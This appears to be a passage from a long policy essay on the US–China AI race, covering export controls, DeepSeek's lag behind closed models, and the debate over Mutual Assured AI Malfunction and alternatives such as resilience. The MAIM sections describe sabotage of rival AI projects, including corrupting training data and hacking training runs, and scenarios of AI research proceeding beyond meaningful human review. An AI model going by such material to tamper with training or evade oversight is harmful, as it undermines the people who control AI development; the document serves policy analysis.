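Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which appeared on the same day, argued the opposite, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. V3 gives this some support. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 American rules by slowing the links between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into reducing the time that chips spend waiting for one another. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause, arguing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies. Either way, efficiency doesn't replace chips, because engineers who get twice as much from each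 chip could still do more with ten times as many.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2025, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote that the controls had cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and prompted China to restrict exports of rare earths. He thought they could also endanger Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, because Beijing might act against the island if it believed that American companies were close to AGI with chips China could not buy. He added that both countries already had enough computing power for the next two generations of models, and that some supporters of the controls admitted a clear advantage might take a decade to appear.

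Triolo and Amodei could both be right about the direction of the controls' effect and still disagree about whether it comes soon enough. Changes in US policy have made this hard to test. The government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but later allowed the more powerful H200 to be sold there under conditions.

Goldstein and Salib's *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) responded to the alarm in Washington and reached the opposite conclusion to Amodei's. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, doubted that China had caught up, but argued that if it had, both countries should race less. They compared the situation to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a huge head start might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

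In the earlier Manhattan Project example, racing beat restraint only for a government with a better than 60% chance of escaping disaster. If losing counts as a disaster, two evenly matched rivals each have at most a 50% chance, so both should prefer a truce. Goldstein and Salib suggest making the truce a joint American–Chinese laboratory with equal control and shared profits, so that both countries get the most powerful systems at the same time.

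They also consider races with "momentum", where each extra step ahead is worth more than the one before, as would happen if AI sped up its own improvement. They argue that a small lead is then worth little, so rivals who are level gain least from investing. This is the weak point of their argument, because if the first small step makes the later, larger ones possible, a far-sighted government would value it for that reason and invest most when level. Their case then depends on the truce, and on each side being able to see that the other is keeping it.

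By May 2026 some critics had rejected the whole idea of a race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI leaks so fast that the leader's progress also advances its rivals. Their main example is R1. OpenAI kept o1's methods secret, but o1's release proved that the approach worked, and rivals then knew where to spend their effort. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies resist copying. The makers of stealth aircraft and of the machines that print the most advanced chips have held leads of decades, because these products depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. This concession matters for AI because AI runs on those chips.

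### The lag since R1

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses this score to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening of the gap since October 2025.

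Chinese companies made most of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi, scored 158.2. DeepSeek was further behind. Its V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146.5, slightly less than o3 had scored seven and a half months earlier. The margin of error on V3.2's score is about nine points wide, so the averages are more reliable than any single comparison.

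The estimates also depend on the tests. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An estimate of four months would then be closer to eight. The post adds that part of the larger gap may come from outside companies running open models badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

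A more basic problem is that a lag in months counts only cases where the follower has already caught up. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a snapshot from June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on another combined index. On the day of the snapshot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Nobody could yet say how long open models would take to reach 60, and the scores would look the same at first if the leader had begun to pull away.

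Chinese models may have lagged further behind in usefulness than in test scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they say that two Chinese models of mid-2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. On their reading, the Chinese models that mattered commercially arrived about 18 months after the panic over DeepSeek.

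Overall, the record since R1 fits the fast-follower account better than the lead-based one. Amodei expected the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models to end quickly, but more than a year later they still could. The lag has grown, as the lead-based account predicts, but only by one month, which is too little to distinguish a trend from noise.

### What a four-month lead is worth

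How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, a rival four months behind is one doubling behind, so when the leader's AI can finish a 16-hour task, the rival's can finish an 8-hour one. If AI then takes over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same four-month lag becomes four doublings, and the rival's AI can finish only a one-hour task.

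An eight-month lag, which the private benchmarks suggest, would mean a factor of 4 at the slower pace and 256 at the faster one.

This is why the short lag of 2025 and 2026 does not refute Aschenbrenner, whose argument is about the faster period. But the example assumes that the lag stays at four months while everything else speeds up. That would happen if followers were held back by things that take a fixed time, such as buying chips or building data centres. If research held them back, and their own AI could do it, they might stay one doubling behind, and the lag would shrink to a month. The evidence from DeepSeek can't show which would happen, because nobody has yet seen a follower chase a leader with fully automated research.

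Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI is the strongest case for a lasting lead, but argue that returns usually diminish, that electricity and hardware will limit progress, and that rivals will catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves. The last point holds only if the leader's progress has slowed by then. As long as both improve exponentially at the same rate, a rival that starts four months late stays behind by the same factor, and the absolute gap widens.

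The leader would also have to use its advantage before it disappeared. The delays that Fearon and Ding describe suggest that turning better AI into weapons takes years. If so, a rival four months behind would have similar AI long before the leader's weapons were ready. A four-month lead is most dangerous where little has to be built, as with cyberattacks.

### What chips and copied answers do to the evidence

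R1 was a poor test of export controls because the United States allowed sales of the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's chips probably arrived before the ban. The effect of tighter rules should show up later, in models that need far more computing power. The difference in scale may be growing. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V3.2, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Better methods may make up for a large shortage of computing power. In the same table, V3.2 took about a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-4 in 2023 and scored about 20 points higher.

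Chips also matter after training, because they limit how many automated researchers a country can run. On the lead-based account, the United States could therefore pull away in an intelligence explosion even if Chinese models matched its own on benchmarks at the start, since benchmarks don't measure this capacity.

The other complication is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them on purpose. OpenAI has accused it of deliberate distillation without publishing evidence. Arbel and Tokson cite a stronger claim from Anthropic, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, drew more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples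 in the main supervised stage of R1's training. Anthropic competes with these companies, but its claim is plausible because distillation costs little and the motive is obvious.

If copying explains much of the short lag, then the lag depends on American companies selling access to their best models. A government project that kept its models secret, as Aschenbrenner wants, would end that access, and followers might fall further behind than they did in 2025. Secrecy has limits, though, since DeepSeek produced R1 within four months of o1's preview even though OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users. R1-Zero also learned to reason from checkable problems, without worked solutions to imitate, although it was built on V3, whose training text already contained plenty of other people's reasoning.

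A leader that kept even the existence of a new method secret would give rivals less to aim for, and neither they nor anyone else could measure its lead.

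## Deterrence by sabotage: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its critics

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on states noticing a rival's bid for superintelligence in time to sabotage it. If a leading country can hide its progress in AI, its rivals may not notice in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the superpowers' vulnerability to each other's nuclear retaliation during the Cold War.

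### How the threat would work

Suppose an American company is about to let AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion", and think it is the most plausible way for one country to leap far ahead. Officials in Beijing would have reason to fear the result whether or not the Americans kept control of it, and promises of good behaviour would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that it would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. (Adam Khoja works with Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety.)

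They also think sabotage is feasible. A leading AI project needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings so large and hot that a government could not easily put them underground. Most laboratories protect their secrets badly, and a powerful state could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on the rival project. It might then sabotage the project covertly, for example by blackmailing an insider into tampering with the training data, or by hacking in and degrading the training so that the finished model performs poorly. They liken this covert stage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium-enrichment plant around 2010. The next step is an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or on nearby power plants. The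 state could then use missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this will probably be unnecessary, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage should be predictable. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited attack on a data centre for the start of a war. They would build the largest data centres far from cities, and reserve sabotage for projects that threatened a rival's survival. Inspectors, perhaps AI systems, could check what a data centre was doing without revealing a company's secrets. Governments would also avoid drastic steps to protect their AI projects from attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

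The strategy's other two parts are nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which includes making chips at home and bringing AI into the armed forces.

The paper presents MAIM partly as a description of the present, claiming that the AI superpowers are already in this position because each could sabotage a rival's project and would have reason to. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's advocates are more cautious, predicting that MAIM will become the default once nations recognize the possibility. The difference matters because a threat can deter only a government that knows about it.

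### The reply from RAND

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* on 13 March, about a week after the paper came out. They doubted that either government could carry out the threat. Mazarr later summarised this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that few people would believe a threat to use them over a training run.

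Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the weaknesses described above, most of which a state could exploit without missiles. Whether those weaknesses are enough depends on how many places a saboteur has to reach. Training the largest models has needed huge clusters of chips in a few places. An intelligence recursion, however, would consist largely of running many copies of a finished AI researcher, which a company could spread over any data centres with suitable chips. The recursion, which Hendrycks most wants to deter, may therefore be harder to attack than the training that comes before it.

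A partial attack would delay a country's AI development. The compute behind leading models was roughly tripling every year when Aschenbrenner wrote. At that rate, a country that lost half its AI chips would regain its previous computing power in under eight months, and one that lost 90% would need about two years. Recovery would take longer if the attack also cut off the supply of new chips.

The RAND analysts also doubted that intelligence about a rival's AI would be good enough to justify a war. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, after years of inspections and satellite photographs, and a software project is easier to hide than a weapons plant. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a premature attack, but they say any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that the inspections and regular talks they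 propose would reduce it. They are right that the danger doesn't come only from MAIM, and inspections would help if both governments allowed them. But a rival that seemed to be hiding a dangerous project would be the least likely to allow them.

### Whether a believable threat would deter

A state might continue its project even if it believed the threat of sabotage. Rehman and colleagues argued that halting would leave the state essentially as badly off as being attacked, since it would lose the project either way. Abecassis, who belongs to the AI-risk community, made a similar point.

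A made-up example shows when this is right. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, halting is worth 0, and a rival has a 90% chance of wrecking the project. If an attack would destroy only the project, carrying on is worth 10 on average, so the threat doesn't deter the state. If the attack would also destroy chips and power plants that the state could have used for other things, the threat deters it once that extra damage exceeds about 11.

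The RAND objection holds for milder sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run. It is weaker for missile strikes, because a country that halted in time would keep its data centres and could go on selling ordinary AI services. But the attacks most likely to deter a determined rival also carry the greatest risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop such a rival. Escalating interference would steer the rival towards less risky methods than a recursion and force it to spend money on protection. If it kept hardening its projects and refused to negotiate, other states would have ample confirmation that its intentions were belligerent.

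This is a smaller claim than deterrence, and the last part of it is doubtful. A government that protects its data centres may simply be afraid that someone will attack them. Two of the RAND critics, Mueller (in a paper with Frelinger) and Mazarr (in a later essay), went on to recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt. If Washington did so while it and Beijing were already trading cyberattacks, Chinese officials who reasoned like Hendrycks and Khoja could see it as proof of an American bid for dominance.

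Mazarr mentions that the threat could also fail if a state reached superintelligence before the attack came and used it to block the attack. That would be possible only if superintelligence arrived quickly and gave its owner enormous power, which Mazarr doubts. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to produce most of its practical advantages. If he is right, no country will suddenly become immune to sabotage, but no rival will have a strong reason to attempt it either. For anyone who shares Hendrycks's premises, though, the objection is serious, because the weaker state would have a reason to attack early.

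### A hair trigger

Mazarr considers instability MAIM's worst problem. He and his RAND colleagues had warned that each side would watch the other's AI projects "with an intensity verging on paranoia", because nobody would know when the critical moment had come. They feared a hair-trigger balance in which a misreading could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for the dangers of racing to superintelligence, and that states would fear a rival's breakthrough even if no one had written about it. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. They think an agreed ladder of responses is safer than improvising.

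This answers part of the objection. The fear would exist without MAIM, but preparing to act on it would add to the danger. A government that wants to be able to sabotage a data centre at short notice has to break into its systems long before a crisis. A defender who finds the intruder can't easily tell whether it came to spy or to destroy. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of American power, water and transport companies to be ready to disrupt those services in a conflict. The American government treated this as a serious threat, although the hackers had disrupted nothing.

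MAIM also reverses a lesson that many strategists take from the Cold War, that nuclear deterrence became more stable once neither side could hope to gain by striking first. Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" by making first strikes part of normal policy. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM works differently from MAD. They describe it as preemption and compare it with the American effort to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. Strategists would usually call this prevention, because the rival is not about to attack. The comparison is also awkward for a scheme meant to keep the peace, since the American effort included bombing Iran in 2025.

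The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state that seeks total dominance is the one trying to coerce everyone else. They expect opinion to move towards their view as officials learn what superintelligence could do. In 1981 the United States joined a unanimous UN Security Council vote condemning Israel for bombing Iraq's nuclear reactor. By 2025 it had changed its position and bombed Iran's nuclear sites itself, though many other governments objected. Most governments do not yet see an AI laboratory as a danger in the way they see a secret nuclear weapons programme, so a country that bombed a laboratory would probably have trouble convincing others that it had acted in self-defence.

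### Deterring the saboteur

MAIM's critics have mostly asked whether threats of sabotage would restrain the leader in AI. It is also hard to see what would stop the follower from attacking a leader that had done nothing unusual.

Suppose the follower sabotages the leader's AI industry, and the leader retaliates in kind. The leader has more to lose, so it loses 9 and the follower loses 5. The follower is worse off, but it has closed the gap by 4. If it cares mainly about its position relative to the leader, the threat of retaliation in kind will not deter it.

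A follower that also cares about its own losses might hold back. If it values each unit of the leader's loss at half a unit of its own, it gains 4.5 from the exchange and loses 5, so it does better not to attack. Attacking benefits it only if it values the leader's loss at more than about 56% of an equal loss of its own. A follower that accepted MAIM's premise that falling far behind in AI threatens a state's survival would put the figure well above 56%.

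The leader could threaten more than retaliation in kind, such as cutting off trade or attacking something outside the AI industry. In this example, the extra punishment would have to cause a loss of more than 4 to deter a follower that cares equally about both losses. Threatening it would widen the dispute, which the ladder is meant to prevent.

A threat of punishment normally works only if the other side expects to be left alone when it complies. If a follower gains by sabotaging the leader's AI whether or not the leader pursues an intelligence recursion, the leader can't protect itself by avoiding one, and has less reason to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because rivals disrupt a project when they see it as a threat. That explains why a follower would attack a dangerous project, but not why it would spare a harmless one.

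A fast follower that expects to copy the leader's next model within months has a reason not to sabotage it. That reason would disappear if the leader stopped releasing its models, or if the follower came to believe that it would never catch up.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja find most criticism based on the nuclear analogy unhelpful because their argument depends on features of AI. The comparison is still useful for identifying the Cold War conditions that MAIM would lack.

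| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites see a missile launch within minutes | Spies have to infer the state of a software project |
| Red line | A nuclear attack | Fully autonomous AI research, which may come by degrees |
| Attribution | A missile's path shows where it came from | Covert sabotage can look like a technical fault |
| Damage | Cities destroyed | Chips and training runs lost, but copies of the model may survive |
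| Speed | About half an hour for a missile to cross between continents, and the victim can still retaliate afterwards | Days to years for a recursion, after which it may be too late to stop the winner |

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the MAIM paper implies, and that a sudden jump in capability could surprise them. Outsiders can count chips and measure a data centre's heat, but DeepSeek has shown that these inputs are only loosely related to results. A government that watched only the largest clusters would miss a rival that had found a much more efficient method, and might panic over a large cluster that was only answering customers' questions.

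Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published Arnold's essay and later Hendrycks's own reply. He and Khoja agree with Arnold that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. They answer, as they do to the RAND authors, that any race to superintelligence would have the same problem, and they propose inspections as a remedy. They hope that fear of sabotage will eventually persuade governments to accept them. This could happen, as it did when Moscow and Washington agreed to count each other's missiles after years of building them, but they could already see the missiles from space when they signed.

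Several critics say that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Oscar Delaney and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast it with nuclear deterrence on this point. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the scheme does have a red line, since disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation without human help. They also say that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

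The first answer works for extreme cases. In less extreme ones, a company's engineers might review every change that an AI makes to its successor but almost never reject one. Its managers could then truthfully say that people were in charge, even if a rival's spies correctly reported that those people made no difference.

The comparison in the second answer does not fit very well. Blacking out a country's power grid is clearly an attack, and only the severity of the response is in doubt. With AI, it would be unclear whether the company had done anything to deserve a response, because training and improving models is its ordinary business. This ambiguity is more dangerous, since a company could cross the line without its own government noticing.

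Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument on attribution. Wildeford and Delaney object that a victim may not know who sabotaged its project. That would matter if MAIM relied on retaliation, but the fear that a training run will fail mysteriously could discourage a company even if it couldn't identify the saboteur.

But this answer conflicts with another part of their case. They write that if talks break down, early attacks can themselves signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that mistakes the attack for a fault will not receive the message, and faults are common. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training one of its Llama 3 models in 2024, mostly because of hardware. A rival could also mistake an accident for sabotage. To send a clear message, the saboteur would have to admit to the attack or make it obvious, and would then lose the protection of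 secrecy.

A sabotaged AI project is also easier to rebuild than a destroyed city. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke and went on to install thousands more. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until governments can move to a system with more reliable verification, so temporary damage could be enough. But relying on temporary damage would mean repeated attacks, and the victim would learn from each one how to protect itself better.

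### Time to respond

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis compares MAIM with Yudkowsky's earlier call for a moratorium. The moratorium would rest on an international agreement, whereas under MAIM a country would limit its own AI development and use threats to make rivals do the same. Abecassis says both plans assume there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it leads to systems smarter than humans. He doubts that an intelligence recursion is such a level, because it might reach superintelligence within days or weeks of starting.

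Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. Aschenbrenner's forecast is in that range. They add that if a recursion proved too fast, governments could use the inspections to enforce an earlier line with a wider margin.

Governments also need time to prepare sabotage. Stuxnet took several years to develop and deploy, even though its makers knew exactly which machines they wanted to break. A state could sabotage a six-month recursion only if it had planned the attack in advance, found out quickly that the recursion had begun, and persuaded its leaders to accept the risk of war. An earlier red line would give states more time, but it would also rule out more of the AI research that companies and governments want to do. Abecassis's objection therefore shows that the line is probably in the wrong place, and Hendrycks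 and Khoja come close to agreeing.

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether a decisive lead is possible, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country could turn a small lead into a large one by fully automating AI research. Nobody has done this yet, so the evidence so far can't settle the disagreement.

Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments have the foresight to consider drastic action against a rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and military hackers already plan ways to disrupt it, so neither needs to believe in superintelligence to get started. This is a good answer for spying and planning, but it does not show that a head of government would approve an attack, and the threat depends on that approval.

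Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the MAIM argument into three claims, the first of which is that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Mazarr writes that most reports on Chinese officials describe a calmer view, in which Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound disadvantage and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If Mazarr is right, China is not yet as frightened as MAIM requires. But officials could become frightened quickly, and a secretive government's private fears are hard to know.

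### When governments attack first

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash draw on the history and theory of war to set out the variables that push leaders towards preventive war, and apply them to AGI. They consider leaders' temptation to use force, either to secure AGI's advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the paper in his newsletter Import AI that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

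Governments' decisions about whether to attack other countries' nuclear programmes have depended on more than the ability to strike. In 1969, after border clashes with China, Soviet officials sounded out the United States about a possible strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. Its military advisers warned that a war in Korea could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and the two governments negotiated a freeze instead. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate.

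Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their nuclear programmes were attacked. No government has yet used military force to destroy the nuclear programme of a country that already had a working arsenal, so it would be unprecedented for the United States or China to bomb the other's data centres. Stuxnet is a better precedent for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, although Iran could not threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation.

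Success in these cases was also temporary or uncertain. After 1981 Iraq began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and international inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. A leader who thinks an attack will drive a rival's project into secrecy has less reason to order one. An AI project would be harder to hide than Iraq's laboratories because it needs so much electricity, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but a government that had lost one data centre would have strong reason to scatter the next ones.

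The "Six Ways" article, by Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues, was fairly reassuring about the risk of war. Import AI, however, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Explaining how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely, but saying little will leave leaders unprepared.

MAIM's advocates have chosen to explain the alarming implications of superintelligence to national security officials, hoping this will lead to talks and inspections. It might, but Clark's reading of Burdette and Demelash suggests that officials who grasp those implications would also be more tempted to attack, and an attack might come before the talks.

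### Data centres as targets in 2026

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and its senior leaders. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones, and in March it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In *Data Center Warfare*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the huge new AI campuses to become high-value targets for the same reason that companies are building them.

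The Iranian strikes support Hendrycks's claim that data centres are vulnerable. They give little evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI, since Iran was already at war and Amazon's centres were not a bid for superintelligence. The centres were also close to Iran, while those in Texas are far beyond the range of the weapons it used, so RAND's doubt about the American and Chinese homelands remains. The AI campuses that American companies are planning in the Gulf would be within that range.

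In September Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote a report for CNAS titled "Superpowers and AGI". According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he wants the United States to prepare for China reaching AGI first. His options range from cyberattacks or physical infiltration, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, to missile and bomb strikes, possibly before China has AGI. He calls the strikes the most dangerous option.

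Press coverage concentrated on the proposed strikes. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards has an entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), and its AI-generated summary says that critics widely regard the idea as reckless. Stokes's warning about escalation suggests that he sees the danger, but a government that plans such strikes has to expect the other side to read about them.

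His list of options closely resembles MAIM's ladder, but MAIM would also require the United States to accept that China may take the same steps against American projects, and to leave those projects open to attack. TechRadar's writer asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. Hendrycks would have to say yes, if the United States were making a bid for dominance and milder measures had failed. American politicians are unlikely to admit this in public, and unless they do, the policy would be a threat against China alone.

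The companies' behaviour also counts against the claim that MAIM already describes the world. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on how AI could speed up AI research, and they say that most leading companies are planning for a recursion. Executives who feared that such plans would provoke sabotage would have good reason to keep quiet about them. Outsiders can't rule out that covert sabotage has begun, since a successful attack might just look like a disappointing model. But the threat does not seem to have deterred the companies so far.

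## What strategists proposed instead: resilience, restraint and reassurance

At RAND, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr have proposed alternatives to MAIM that depend on making American AI hard to cripple, because a rival has little reason to attack something it can't destroy. Their colleague Brian Jackson recommends some of the same measures because of the damage accidents could do. None of the three asks the United States to stop developing AI or to stake its security on reaching AGI first.

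### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller says a rival might attack power lines, the models themselves and people, from researchers to investors, as well as obvious targets such as data centres and chip factories. His three ways of averting an attack are "protect and preempt" (denial), "threaten and respond" (punishment) and "reassure and reward" (positive incentives).

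Protection includes missile defences, concealment, stronger buildings, better computer security and spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. Britain used spare capacity in the Second World War after German bombers wrecked the main Spitfire works in Southampton in September 1940. A new factory near Birmingham was already making the plane, and the Southampton firm moved its work into garages, a laundry and a bus depot.

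Governments and companies have to pay for protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Spare capacity and strict security also slow research, and Mueller points out that the more people value being first, the more this will bother them. If computing power triples every year, a project that gives up 10% of its computing power for safety falls about five weeks behind, which is more than a quarter of a four-month lead. Incomplete protection may achieve little, because an attacker can choose the weak point. A low chance of success may not deter attackers when an attempt costs almost nothing, as with many cyberattacks.

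The "preempt" half of this approach involves destroying a rival's means of attack before it can use them. If the United States or China did this to the other, it could start the war that preemption was meant to prevent.

Threats may cost less, since the United States already pays for armed forces that could fight China. Mueller thinks those forces, and the nuclear arsenal behind them, do much to discourage a large missile attack on American AI, but less to discourage a small one, because nobody expects a nuclear war over one damaged data centre. A leader can make a milder threat more believable by committing to it in public, and a clear line also shows a rival how far it can safely go. Barack Obama made such a commitment in 2012 when he called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line, but after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus the next year, he accepted a Russian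 plan to remove the weapons instead of ordering air strikes.

Mueller mentions that a state could also make retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, so that an attack on them would look more serious. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, instead recommends building data centres far from cities so that a limited attack stays limited.

Reassurance matters because leaders compare an attack with what they expect to happen if they do nothing. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although some of its own commanders doubted that it could win a long war. An American oil embargo had made waiting look worse. A government might make waiting look better to a rival by opening its projects to inspection, sharing technology, or leaving its own data centres open to attack. But governments can break their promises. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the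 Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Mueller therefore prefers benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave.

A government can't fully protect its AI industry and also reassure a rival by leaving that industry exposed. If China could wreck American AI within a week, it would have less to fear from an American lead, but it would also be tempted to use that power. If the United States removed that vulnerability, China would lose its leverage over American behaviour. Mueller proposes starting with measures that threaten nobody, such as backup power supplies, which can't be used to attack China as the missiles needed for a threat of punishment can. Better tools for tracing cyberattacks also seem to him to have no strategic drawback.

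Mueller is right that measures such as backup power are not weapons, but a rival government that believes AI can give a decisive advantage will worry more about the AI that the backup power keeps running. It will find a well-protected project more frightening than a poorly protected one. Mueller therefore advises the American government not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he admits that the government has little influence compared with companies that have strong reasons to excite investors.

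He also acknowledges that China might not want to attack, either because it hoped to gain more as a fast follower or because its leaders doubted that Washington could control what a private laboratory had built.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his 2026 alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". It begins with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. The two countries would support this commitment by being open about their plans and cooperating against shared dangers such as AI-designed pathogens. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others. It would gather much more intelligence on foreign AI and on accidents and misuse, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind.

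The most important element is resilience across society. This includes dispersing and concealing AI infrastructure, protecting power and water systems, improving computer security, training the public and preparing to operate when systems fail. Mazarr compares the result to the secure retaliatory forces of the Cold War. An attacker could not expect to get away with a strike, because the victim would still have many ways to respond.

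Mazarr concedes that promises alone would not solve the problem, because the United States and China do not trust each other enough. In September 2015, for example, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by late 2018 a senior American official was accusing China of breaking the agreement.

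Parts of the plan work against each other. Mazarr wants the United States to hide some of its AI infrastructure and also to learn as much as possible about China's. If China took the same sensible precautions, each side would see less of the other. American officials would then have more trouble judging whether they were falling behind, and their efforts to stay even might look much like racing.

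### Riding out the arrival of AGI

In "AGI Rideout," published in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller propose a way for the United States to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options as possible open afterwards. They do not offer it as a way to win the race or slow it down. The strategy combines a more resilient AI industry with the ability to develop countermeasures quickly when a rival applies AI to new weapons.

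They drew the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. Besides the Polaris submarines, American planners relied on missiles in concrete silos miles apart and on a command post that the air force kept in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990.

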